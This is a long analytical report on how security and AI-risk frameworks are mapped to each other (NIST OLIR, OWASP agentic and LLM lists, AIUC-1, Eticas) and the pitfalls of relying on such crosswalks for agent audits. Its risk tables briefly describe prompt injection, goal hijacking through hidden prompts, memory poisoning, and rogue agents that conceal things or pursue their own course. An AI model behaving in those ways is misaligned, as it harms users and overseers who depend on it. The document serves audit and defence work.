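NIST does not validate every mapping in the catalogue. When a third party maps a document that NIST doesn't own, NIST checks the submission's format but not its claims about how the items are related, according to Keller and colleagues. They add that using a mapping does not show that an organisation complies with anything. NIST's *Informative Reference Catalog* advises federal civilian agencies to look first for mappings by government authors and to use third-party mappings only if no government ones exist.

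Mappers may also score the strength of each link from 0 to 10. Barrett, Keller and colleagues (2024), in *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program*, the guide for people who submit mappings, set the score at 10 for equal items and 0 for unrelated ones, and leave the scores in between to expert judgement, with no prescribed method. They also tell mappers to choose the rationale and relation that give the highest score. This makes sense if the aim is to help readers find related text, but it biases an audit in the wrong direction, because a company that wants to know what it has missed would be better off with the lowest defensible score.

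### Why chains of links fail

Mapping ten documents directly to one another takes 45 mappings, one for each pair. If mappers link nine of them to the tenth, they need only nine mappings, and software can derive the rest by following links through the shared document. The OLIR catalogue has a tool that does this. For instance, one requirement in SP 800-171, NIST's rules for contractors that hold sensitive government information, links to CM-8, the SP 800-53 control for keeping an inventory of system components. CM-8 links to four outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework, so an analyst comparing the contractor rules with the framework can start with those four.

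Keller and colleagues recommend the tool as a starting point and warn against treating its output as a final result. The inferred links are neither verified nor authoritative. Implementing one item does not mean implementing the other, even where the relation between them is labeled "equal".

Three small sets are enough to show the problem. Let A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3, 4}. A intersects B because both contain 2, and B intersects C because both contain 3, but A and C have nothing in common. Suppose the demands are these:

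1. Keep a list of the agent's tools.
2. Name an owner for each tool.
3. Name an owner for each database.
4. Back up each database.

A company that meets A has a list of tools with a name beside each. If it takes credit for C because A maps to B and B maps to C, it is claiming backups it never made.

Some relations do pass along a chain. The table covers the most useful combinations.

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
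|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relation | A has the same relation to C as B has |
| Superset of | Superset of | A is a superset of C |
| Subset of | Subset of | A is a subset of C |
| Superset of | Subset of | They share at least all of B |
| Superset of | Intersects with | They share at least what B and C share |
| Subset of | Not related to | They share nothing |
| Subset of | Superset of | Nothing, as with {1}, {1, 2} and {2} |
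| Subset of | Intersects with | Nothing, as with {1}, {1, 2} and {2, 3} |
| Intersects with | Intersects with | Nothing, as with {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4} |

Meeting A earns full credit for C only if every link between them is "equal" or "superset of". A chain of "subset of" links is logically valid, but A may cover very little of C. Keller and colleagues point out that one NIST control, on authenticating to a cryptographic module, specifies a single part of a framework outcome about managing all identities and credentials. A company that has implemented only that control has achieved very little of the outcome.

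The table also assumes that every link uses the same rationale. If one mapper compared wording and the next compared function, "subset" can point in opposite directions, as with the two TLS controls, and the chain does not establish any relationship between the controls at its ends.

Even when each link in a chain of crosswalks joins controls that look nearly equal, the controls at the two ends may have nothing in common. Suppose six documents each have a control with ten demands, and each control shares eight demands with the next. Each link could reasonably earn a score of 8 out of 10. At most two shared demands can drop out at each step, so the first and third controls must share at least six and the first and fourth at least four, but the first and sixth may share none.

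Chaining mappings through a broad control is especially unreliable. In NIST's table, the ISO control A.6.1.1 appears beside 25 SP 800-53 controls, since nearly every policy involves someone's responsibilities. Software that treated any two controls with a common ISO match as related would produce 300 pairs from A.6.1.1 alone (25 × 24 ÷ 2). It would pair the authorization of systems with the contingency plan, and the physical protection policy with the management of outside suppliers. A person can see that the controls in these pairs have little in common except that they all involve someone's responsibilities.

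Chains can also miss real connections. Keller and colleagues note that an item in one document may be related to an item in another even if neither has a match in the Cybersecurity Framework. Comparing the documents only through the framework will miss that relationship.

### Coverage depends on the direction

Crosswalk tables look symmetrical, but coverage isn't. If X and Y are the sets of demands in two documents, then

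coverage of Y by X = |X ∩ Y| / |Y|

where the top of the fraction counts the demands they share and the bottom counts all the demands in Y. Suppose X has ten demands and Y has four, all of which are also in X. Then X covers 100% of Y, while Y covers 40% of X. A seller can print either number under the heading "X–Y mapping".

NIST's 2015 table lists 240 SP 800-53 controls that were in force, and for 104 of them the ISO column reads "None". Another 27 have only matches with an asterisk. So 57% of the controls have some ISO counterpart, but only about 45% have one without an asterisk. The unmatched controls include penetration testing, continuous monitoring, input validation and output filtering. These matter a great deal to an agent audit because attackers can put hostile instructions in an agent's input and steal records through its output.

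SP 800-53 appears to cover the ISO standard much better than the ISO standard covers SP 800-53. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 — SP 800-53 Coverage* estimates how well the SP 800-53 controls address each of 117 clauses of the ISO standard. The average is 84.5%, with 78 clauses in the top band and one in the bottom band. This result isn't strictly comparable with the figures from NIST's 2015 table, because it is an average of expert weightings based on later editions of both documents, while the NIST figures are simple row counts. Still, the gap is about what one would expect between a huge catalogue of specific controls and a shorter standard for a management system. A company that complies with SP 800-53 has probably done most of what the ISO standard requires, but a company with an ISO certificate should not assume it has done most of what SP 800-53 requires.

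A label in the OLIR catalogue can lead readers to make the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues explain that developers mark a mapping as "comprehensive" if every item in the outside document has a match in the NIST document. A three-item checklist could be marked "Yes" against the whole of SP 800-53, because NIST controls without a match don't affect the label.

"None" in NIST's table means that analysts looked for a counterpart and found none, but a blank in someone's spreadsheet may only mean that they ran out of time. The *Control Mapping Model v1.2.0 XML Format Reference*, NIST's technical guide to OSCAL mappings, tells users to infer nothing from what a mapping leaves out, because nobody can quantify how complete it is. An auditor who reports every blank as a gap is therefore also mistaken.

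### One control, many credits

Most controls do more than one job, so mappers link them to more than one requirement. NIST's draft mapping between version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-53 has 746 links between 108 outcomes and 214 controls, according to myctrl.tools' *Cross-Framework Mappings*. That averages about 3.5 outcomes per control and nearly seven controls per outcome. These links are legitimate, but a company that reported each one as a separate piece of evidence would turn 214 controls into 746 items.

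Reusing evidence is often right. SP 800-53 provides for common controls, which one part of an organisation runs on behalf of many systems. A facilities office might manage locks and power for a whole building. Every system in the building inherits that protection, so nobody needs to test it again for each system.

The same goes for legal duties. If four laws each require a company to keep access records and one log meets all four requirements, an auditor can report that the company has met four duties, provided the log contains what each law requires and covers the right system over the right period. A log of staff logins at head office does not show what an agent did with its own credentials, even if the requirements for staff and agent records both have "access logging" in the title.

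Double counting occurs when a reader mistakes the number of satisfied requirements for the number of safeguards. Suppose a person approves each email before an agent sends it, but misses one harmful email in ten. The company credits this step against three requirements: preventing unauthorised actions, restricting unsafe tool calls and preventing leaks of personal data. A reader who assumes these are three independent safeguards, each with that miss rate, will expect one harmful email in a thousand to get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). All three rows of the crosswalk may be accurate, but they rely on the same approval step, so one in ten will actually get through.

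A.6.1.1 could mislead in a similar way. Since it appears beside 25 NIST controls, one chart of responsibilities could appear as evidence 25 times. In 17 of those rows, the ones for policies and procedures in each family of controls, it is listed with at least five other ISO controls, and none of them has an asterisk. These rows don't show whether any one of the ISO controls is enough or whether the company needs all of them. NIST's analysts surely meant something closer to the second reading, but the first would let a chart replace an entire written policy on, say, physical protection.

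The number of links is therefore a poor measure of how well a company is protected, because it depends partly on how finely each standard divides its requirements. If a standards body split one access rule into four, the company's score could rise by three without anyone changing a setting.

### When one of the documents changes

A crosswalk maps a particular edition of one standard to a particular edition of another, and either standard can be revised. An early version of the reference table for NIST's Cybersecurity Framework links the outcome "Physical devices and systems within the organization are inventoried" to ISO control A.7.1.1. In the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the inventory of assets is A.8.1.1, and A.7.1.1 covers screening people before hiring them. Because A.7.1.1 is still a valid code, a company may not notice the mismatch and could file its background checks as evidence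 of a device inventory.

Even NIST takes time to update its crosswalks. The 2013 ISO edition appeared in October of that year, and NIST finalized its revised mapping about fifteen months later, in January 2015. Version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework also needed a new crosswalk to SP 800-53, and NIST published a draft for comment in May 2024, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *NIST asks for feedback on online mapping of CSF 2.0* (2024). Companies that rely on a consultant's spreadsheet may wait longer. An article on DZone, a site for software developers, calls such spreadsheets "instantly stale" when a standard such as PCI DSS moves to a new version.

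A mapping can also change while both documents stay the same. Unified Compliance, a company that sells mappings, reviewed its mapping of the fourth revision of SP 800-53 and listed the results in *Legacy Re-Mapping NIST 800-53 R4 Changes* (2020). Some requirements now link to a different control in the company's catalogue because it wrote a better match after the first mapping. Two auditors who used the same edition of SP 800-53 and the same vendor, a year apart, could have given a company credit for different controls.

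The OLIR format handles revisions fairly well. Each entry names the editions of both documents and has its own version number, and a change that might force users to redo their work counts as a new major version. NIST can archive a mapping once the outside document is obsolete, but somebody still has to notice when a document is out of date. NIST's *National Online Informative References Program* (2020), the programme's home page, was updated in July 2026 but still gave version 1.1 of the Cybersecurity Framework as an example of a document to map to, more than two years after version 2.0 came out.

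A crosswalk needs more upkeep as it covers more documents. If each document gets a new edition every five years on average, a crosswalk between two of them needs review about every two and a half years, and one that connects twenty needs it about four times a year.

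## How the agent risk lists and their crosswalks are made

An auditor who writes "ASI01" in a report relies on decisions by OWASP's volunteers about which ten risks to list, where each category ends, and which controls to match to it. The volunteers have made these decisions by expert review, by vote and, since 2026, partly by counting incidents.

### The agentic list

According to OWASP (2025), the agentic list took more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies. The team published an early draft and received thousands of comments. Sotiropoulos and colleagues led the work, with a review board that included members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon and several security vendors. They do not describe a vote or a count of incidents. They present the ten categories as a response to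 real events, and their launch post names an incident for six of them.

| Category | What goes wrong | Incident named |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden prompts make an agent send data out | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | An agent puts legitimate tools to destructive use | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let an agent act far outside its scope | None |
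| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent uses while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Plain-language instructions open a way to run code remotely | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Poisoned memory changes behaviour long afterwards | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Fake messages misdirect groups of agents | None |
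| ASI08 Cascading Failures | False signals spread through automated pipelines and do growing damage | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Polished explanations lead people to approve harmful actions | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent conceals things or pursues its own course | Replit |

Much of the overlap comes from how broadly OWASP words ASI01. In the passage that Sunglasses quotes from the list, an attacker can use "a variety of techniques" to change an agent's goals, the tasks it picks or how it makes decisions. This wording doesn't specify a technique, while OWASP defines several other categories by technique. An attack that changes an agent's task by planting a false memory therefore falls under both ASI06 and ASI01. One that does so by faking a message from another agent falls under ASI07 and ASI01, and also under ASI08 if the effects spread.

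Category totals are therefore hard to add up. If a report has five findings under ASI01 and three under ASI06, and the auditor could give the same problem both labels, there may be anywhere from five to eight distinct problems.

The passage also starts with attackers, so it leaves out an agent that drifts from its task on its own. ASI08, ASI09 and ASI10 cover more failures that involve no attacker, because a false signal or a persuasive but wrong explanation can arise without one. But an agent that misreads one invoice and pays the wrong supplier fits none of the three, because it hasn't started a cascade, persuaded anyone or concealed anything.

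### A vote and 7,714 incidents

The LLM list, whose 2026 edition came out in August, has a more explicit method. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, describes how OWASP ranked the risks. Practitioners voted, as in earlier editions, and OWASP then checked the vote against incidents from public vulnerability databases. It collected 7,714 incidents and classified 6,639 of them, leaving out the other 14% because they lacked enough detail. The vote counts for 75% of the ranking and the incident data for 25%.

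Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws that somebody found in a product, whether or not anyone was hurt, so "incident" is a loose term for their entries. Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, says the vote measures what worries practitioners and the incident data measures real-world harm. He seems right about the vote, but such databases usually can't measure harm.

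The vote and the incident data differed most on two risks. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incident data alone. Misinformation, meaning false output that people or other software rely on, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, and finished seventh overall.

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", meaning that so many teams work to prevent it that few clean exploits reach public databases. This may well be true, but the count would also be low if victims seldom noticed an injection, or if most injections hit companies' own agents, which have no entry in a database of product flaws. Invicti treats the low count as proof that defences work, which the data can't establish. Reading a low count as good defence in one case and a high count as neglected danger in the other also seems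 too convenient, because together the two readings can explain almost any result.

A small calculation shows what the weights do. Suppose each risk gets a vote score *V* and an incident score *D*, both from 0 to 100. Then

score = 0.75*V* + 0.25*D*

and four invented risks come out like this:

| Risk | *V* | *D* | Score at 75/25 | Score at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feared, rarely reported | 90 | 5 | 68.75 | 47.5 |
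| Middling on both | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Little feared, often reported | 15 | 90 | 33.75 | 52.5 |
| Little feared, rarely reported | 15 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |

OWASP counts one point in the vote as much as three in the incident data, so a rarely reported risk can still rank first if practitioners fear it enough. Equal weights would reverse the order of the top three risks. Neither weighting is wrong, but auditors shouldn't treat a risk's rank as a measure of how often it occurs.

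The last row of the table is the worrying one. When an agent issues slightly wrong refunds for months, there is no attacker and no product flaw, so the failure is unlikely to appear in a vulnerability database, and security practitioners have little reason to vote for it. Adding incident data to the vote doesn't help catch a risk that both sources miss.

The 75/25 split is also not enough to reproduce OWASP's order. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data, so if OWASP had averaged the ranks, its weighted average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. If both put it second, its average would be 2, and it would have finished ahead of prompt injection. OWASP must therefore have used scores with wider gaps than ranks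 have, or made some allowance for the defence effect. An auditor who cites the ranking as data-driven should know that prompt injection is first despite its low rank in the data.

### What moved between editions

The 2026 edition kept nearly all the names from 2025, but it changed the order and the scope of most entries.

| Category in 2026 | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Change in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
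| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Adds images, audio and video, lasting effects through memory, and damage through agents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | None that Invicti reports |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Adds references to the agentic list |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Includes misplaced trust in artifacts |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Absorbs the subversion of fine-tuning |
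| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Moves from denial of service to attacks that run up large costs cheaply |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Moves from users who trust false text to wrong actions by software |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | Replaces "system prompt leakage" and adds tool descriptions, retrieved text and other hidden material |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | None |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Adds terminals, coding tools and programs that fetch outside content automatically |

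Only LLM01 and LLM02 still refer to the same risks as in 2025. LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026, and the other seven codes from LLM03 onwards also refer to different risks now. If a company's findings database stores the code without the year, someone who compares the two years will see excessive agency fall and unbounded consumption rise, even if the company's agents haven't changed.

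Storing the names instead solves only part of the problem. Suppose an auditor found five leaked system prompts in 2025. In 2026 the auditor finds four, along with four leaked tool descriptions, and files all eight under hidden context exposure. The category total has risen by 60%, even though the number of leaked system prompts fell from five to four. To compare the years properly, someone has to go back to the findings and sort them all by one edition's definitions.

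A risk's rank also depends on the other risks in the list. Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP widened its scope, and Invicti attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent. A company that tested output handling less because of its new rank would be reacting to changes in other risks.

In this edition, OWASP replaced the framework links in each entry with a single appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks. The appendix gives the version of each framework, so a reader can tell when a mapping is out of date. OWASP also distinguishes the LLM list from the agentic list for the first time. The LLM list covers models used as components in an application, and the agentic list covers models that act. Most agents fit both descriptions, so an auditor needs both lists, which together have twenty categories that overlap considerably.

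Every such revision creates work for crosswalk maintainers. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, up from 17 in version 2.0.0 of the *genai security crosswalk*. That makes 1,275 vulnerability-framework pairs, and a new edition of the LLM list alone requires maintainers to recheck 250 of them.

### From agent risks to AIUC-1

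The crosswalk between the agentic list and AIUC-1 is smaller, and more useful to study because AIUC wrote its standard for agents. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) group AIUC-1's controls into six domains and compare the standard to SOC 2, an audit report that companies use to show customers that their safeguards exist and operate. They think AIUC-1 mainly examines the organisation's controls, although its technical tests examine the system itself more than ISO/IEC 42001 does.

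The OWASP GenAI Security Project published this two-way crosswalk in May 2026. Ten risks and 51 requirements (the number in AIUC's July release) make 510 possible pairs. OWASP's summary describes controls as "related" to risks or aligned with them. Under NIST's definitions, that wording supports only a concept crosswalk, the weakest style.

Its gap analysis is more informative than the links. Among the eight areas it covers, OWASP singles out these:

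- agent identity, such as knowing which agent acted and on whose authority
- runtime containment, or limiting an agent while it is working
- monitoring of the system's architecture
- supply chain attestation, meaning evidence of where components came from
- schema controls, which check the structure of data such as messages and tool inputs

These weak spots are close to the centre of several agentic risks, particularly ASI03, ASI04 and ASI07. OWASP's own analysis is a good reason not to assume that an AIUC-1 certificate covers all ten risks about equally well, though a buyer who saw the certificate beside a crosswalk to all ten might do so. AIUC has released a new version of its standard since May, and an auditor should check whether that version closes any of the gaps.

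One row in the taxonomy from Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, shows how much a single link to AIUC-1 can support. The row covers "PII leakage", the exposure of personally identifiable information. Galdon Clavell and colleagues code it as an exact match for A006, AIUC-1's requirement to prevent such leaks. They also assessed the risk using published results for an early version of GPT-4 on DecodingTrust, a public benchmark. Researchers put email addresses into the model's context and counted how often it disclosed them. It did so in 0% of trials with no example to follow, 51% after one example of a disclosure and 84% after three. Eticas grades this E, the worst on its scale.

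From this row and these results, an auditor could write that the model disclosed email addresses in 84% of trials under the hardest condition tested, and that the result is relevant to A006. The auditor could not write that a company using the model fails A006, because the company may have a filter that catches addresses in the model's output. The 0% result would not show that the company passes either, since a model can disclose no addresses in an easy test even without safeguards. To reach a verdict on A006, the auditor has to examine the company's safeguards and test the deployed agent with them switched on.

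The label "exact" is doubtful because a leak is a harm and A006 is an instruction to prevent one. Galdon Clavell and colleagues raise this objection in their entry on discrimination, where they avoid an exact match with an ISO control because "a harm and an activity are not the same kind of thing". They have also since widened the leakage risk to include confidential and proprietary data. A006 is about personal data, so it now matches only part of the risk, and anyone who carries the old label over to the new edition will overstate the link.

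### One risk and seven frameworks

Eticas labels its links more carefully than most. Its taxonomy has 70 subcategories of risk, mapped to 18 outside frameworks, and each link is labelled exact, close, broad, narrow or related. "Broad" means the outside item is wider than the Eticas risk, and "narrow" means it covers only part of that risk. The taxonomy also sorts the frameworks into three tiers, so that readers can tell a link to a law from a link to a research catalogue.

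Galdon Clavell and colleagues summarise the links in a table that gives each broad category its best match in each framework. Counting the cells for five of the eight published categories gives the following:

| Eticas category | Frameworks with a close or exact match | With a weaker match only | With none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 12 | 1 | 5 |
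| Security and misuse | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Agentic AI | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Environmental impact | 4 | 0 | 14 |

They conclude that only IBM's AI Risk Atlas and frameworks written specifically for agents cover agent risks directly. But their table also shows a close match with AIR 2024, a catalogue of 314 risk types that researchers extracted from regulations and company policies. Of the seven laws and standards in the tier that matters most for compliance, only AIUC-1 has a close match for agent risks. The EU AI Act has a weaker one, and the other five, including ISO/IEC 42001, have none.

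Older rules can still apply to agents. An agent that screens job applicants can fall under the EU AI Act's rules for employment systems, even though the Act has few terms for tool use and cascading failures. But the missing links show that an auditor who works only from the Act or from ISO/IEC 42001 will find few prompts to test what makes agents different.

The table can also overstate coverage, since one close match from any subcategory is enough for a whole category. It also can't reveal a risk that Eticas missed, because that risk has no row. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore also checked in the other direction, from the twelve risk areas in NIST's guidance on generative AI to their own taxonomy. They found that the taxonomy covers seven areas directly and four partially, but doesn't cover intellectual property. They report that gap instead of claiming a weak match.

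Their boldest claim concerns the leakage risk. "One risk, mapped once, discharges evidence against all seven regimes," they write, adding that this holds at the conceptual level. The seven are very different things:

| Framework | What it is | Match with PII leakage |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Private standard with certification | Exact |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Research catalogue | Exact |
| AIR 2024 | Research catalogue | Exact |
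| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Company's catalogue | Exact |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Voluntary guidance | Close |
| W3C Data Privacy Vocabulary | Shared vocabulary for privacy law | Close |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Law | Narrow |

Four of the seven "regimes" require nothing of the company, because nobody can violate the MIT repository or the IBM atlas. NIST's guidance is voluntary. That leaves one private standard and one law, and the law is the weakest match of all. In Eticas's mapping, Article 15(5) is about attacks on confidentiality. An agent that sends one customer's records to another by mistake would be a case of PII leakage, but probably not one the article addresses. The shared label still helps people find the relevant texts, and the same test result may be useful evidence in more than one assessment, although it does not settle any of them.

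### Different objects, different verdicts

Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, explains why even an accurate link can't carry a verdict from one framework to another. He compares the EU AI Act, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and finds that they differ in what they govern:

| | EU AI Act | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Binding law | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary standard with certification |
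| What it governs | An AI system, and the companies that provide or use it | The work of managing risk over a system's life | An organisation's management system |
| How it treats risk | Assigns a tier in advance, mostly by intended purpose | Measures risk in context | Assesses risk to and from the organisation, and improves continually |
| Evidence | Conformity assessment and technical documents | Records of the work, with no certificate | Certificate and audit trail |

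Each would treat the email case from the start differently. An assistant that summarises mail probably isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the duties for high-risk systems would not apply to it, even if it leaked many records. Data-protection law is a separate matter. An assessor using NIST's framework would consider how likely and how harmful the leak is in this company, and could well call the risk severe. An ISO auditor would ask whether the company had assessed the risk and whether it corrects its processes after a failure, so a company that leaked the records could keep its certificate if it handled the leak properly through its management system.

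The reverse can also happen, as in Dhiman's example of a credit-scoring system that the law treats as high-risk because of its purpose, even if careful measurement finds little remaining risk. He argues that a company should record all the verdicts and never average them.

He also says that treating a voluntary certificate as evidence of compliance with a statute is a "category error" with legal consequences. An ISO certificate, which typically lasts three years with yearly checks, shows that an organisation has a working management system, but not that the training data for a particular system meets Article 10 of the Act. The EU plans to adopt harmonised standards under Article 40, and a company that conforms to one of them will be legally presumed to conform with the Act.

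Dhiman proposes a crosswalk of his own, in which a company keeps one library of controls and one body of evidence for all three frameworks, with links back to each source. The proposal is conceptual, and he has not tested it in real organisations. Still, it suggests a sensible approach in which companies share evidence across frameworks, as Eticas wants, provided that somebody judges the evidence separately under each one.

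### What the lists are for

The OWASP GenAI Security Project calls its agentic list "a clear starting point for reducing agentic AI risks" and addresses it to builders, defenders and decision-makers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* similarly describes the LLM list as an aid for developers, data scientists and security staff who want to improve and prioritise their work. An auditor who treats testing the ten categories as a complete audit is using the list for something OWASP did not promise.

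OWASP has not always discouraged this. In the launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced an "Agentic Adoption Challenge", which offers recognition and certification to organisations that put the list into practice. Certification gives companies a reason to stop at the list, even though it is meant as a starting point. OWASP also recommends its large crosswalk for assessing coverage gaps.

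The network company Cisco has published one of the more specific criticisms of the OWASP lists. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, credit OWASP with turning scattered research into categories that people can understand and test. But they find the lists narrow by design, with little about the stages of an AI system's life or about harmful content. They add that the lists lack detail on how attacks appear in practice and are hard for teams to turn into controls.

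The complaint about controls is partly fair. "Agent Goal Hijack" describes an outcome, and an engineer who wants to prevent it has to work out which of several possible causes to address. The OWASP list does include mitigations, though, and OWASP has since added the crosswalk to AIUC-1. In September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project also took over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce limits on agents while they run. Some of the other criticism is out of date. Chang and colleagues rated OWASP "No" for risks that involve several kinds of media, but the 2026 LLM list now includes instructions hidden in images, audio and video.

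They also had a product to promote. Their comparison rates frameworks on seven dimensions, and Cisco's own framework is the only one with "Yes" on all seven. It is bigger, with 40 attack techniques and 112 subtechniques, and that detail should help a tester who wants to know how an attack works. But its top level is a list of 19 attacker objectives. If an agent paid the wrong supplier by mistake, an auditor would have to file the error under an attacker's objective, even though there was no attacker, or look under harmful content, where "Hallucinations / Misinformation" is one of 25 entries.

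## Experiments on whether lists help people find problems

An incomplete list does more harm if auditors don't notice what is missing and so don't look for it. In psychology experiments about a car that won't start, people mostly didn't notice what a list left out. Security researchers, however, have found that catalogues of threats can improve experts' work. These results could both be right, because the security researchers studied how people work with a list, not whether they notice what it omits.

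### A car that will not start

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into groups of possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave college students a tree for a car that fails to start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus a category called "All Other Problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each category caused. Some saw a pruned tree with three of the six main branches missing. All the students read instructions saying that the main categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

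Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results. Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other". They put 19.5% under the starting system, 14.4% under ignition and 5.1% under mischief. If those three branches are missing, their failures belong under "other", which should rise to

7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 = 46.8%

Students who saw that pruned tree put only 14.0% there. The table compares the three pruned groups with 93 students and 13 mechanics who saw the full tree. The last column shows what people would have answered if they had completely forgotten the missing branches and scaled up their other estimates to total 100%.

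| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" in full tree | "Other" in pruned tree | Correct value | Value if completely forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 16.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 9.7% |

The first group of students came very close to complete forgetting. Their estimate for the battery rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, exactly what scaling up would give.

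The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems slightly harsh. Mechanics who saw those branches gave them 38.1 percentage points, and mechanics who didn't see them gave "other" 15.5 points more, so about 41% of the missing share was correctly moved to "other". For students with the same pruned tree, the figure was 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, but later work also suggests that knowledge helps. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes an experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still adjusted too little.

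An auditor who divided 100 hours according to the first group's estimates would spend 14 on problems missing from the list, while an auditor who had seen the full list would spend 47 on them. Unlike someone working from OWASP's agentic list, the students also had the help of an "other" row and instructions on the same page warning that the categories were incomplete.

In a second study, people who saw pruned trees also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall. A short list might therefore make an agent look safer, as well as directing attention to the wrong places.

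Participants in these experiments made estimates and didn't have to repair a car. A mechanic who checks every listed cause and finds nothing will keep looking, because the car still won't start. An auditor often has no such signal, since an agent with an undiscovered fault can look just like an agent without one. The experiments also didn't compare the estimates with real breakdown records. The "correct" values were only those that would have been consistent with the answers of people who saw the full tree.

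### When one branch becomes two

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people thought a branch was more important when the tree showed it as two branches. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some branches had only small effects. This suggests that giving a risk a second row on a list raises its apparent importance more than lengthening its description does.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* offers an explanation. People seem to start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little towards what they actually believe. A simple version is

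judged share = *w* × (*k*/*n*) + (1 − *w*) × *b*

where *n* is the number of categories, *k* is how many of them the risk occupies, *b* is the share the person would give it on reflection, and *w* is how strongly the equal split pulls on the answer. Suppose *b* is 10% and *w* is 0.3. With one category out of seven, the judged share is 11.3%. If someone splits that category so that the risk occupies two out of eight, it rises to 14.5%, although nobody has learned anything about the risk.

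In that paper's five studies, people who knew more about the subject showed less bias, but even top experts in decision analysis showed some. Agent auditors often see this kind of splitting. Hidden instructions in an email appear as prompt injection on OWASP's LLM list and can appear again as Agent Goal Hijack on its agentic list. An auditor who puts the two lists side by side might spend too much time on such attacks, even without counting any finding twice.

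However, starting from equal shares can't fully explain the results from the pruned trees. With four categories, an equal split would put 25% under "other", and the first group of students should have believed about 47%. Any average of the two is at least 25%, but they answered 14%, so something else must have made them forget the missing causes.

### Why the missing causes disappear

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons:

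- **Availability:** people don't think of causes that the tree doesn't mention.
- **Ambiguity:** people do think of such a cause but put it in one of the remaining branches, because the boundaries between branches are unclear.
- **Credibility:** people assume that whoever drew the tree would have included anything important.

To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, Russo and Kolzow watched people come up with causes and sort them into branches, and varied how credible the cover story for the tree was. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse where the tree's designers had left causes or categories unclear. Credibility explained none of the effect, even though people had clear expectations about what a believable fault tree looks like.

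Availability and ambiguity would cause different problems in an audit. If an auditor never thinks to test whether an agent confuses two customers with similar names, the audit has no finding about it, and someone would have to run more tests to find out whether it does. If the auditor does test this but files the result under Tool Misuse, the label is misleading, but a reviewer who reads the original finding can correct it.

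The credibility result suggests that a disclaimer won't help much, because trust in the designer was not why people overlooked causes. But auditors may trust OWASP more than students trusted a diagram of a car, so a disclaimer could help more with a famous list.

Making people list what "other" might contain looks more promising. In one experiment, 32 men who had experience planning searches for missing people estimated where a lost person might be. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability to the person being outside it. The method can also make estimates too high, since most of the men gave the separate scenarios probabilities that added up to too much. An auditor planning tests could still use it by writing down five ways the agent might fail that the list may not cover, before opening the list.

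### Catalogues for air traffic security

The most favourable evidence for lists comes from European air traffic management. *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) reports that non-experts with catalogues identified threats and controls of the same quality as those identified by security experts without catalogues.

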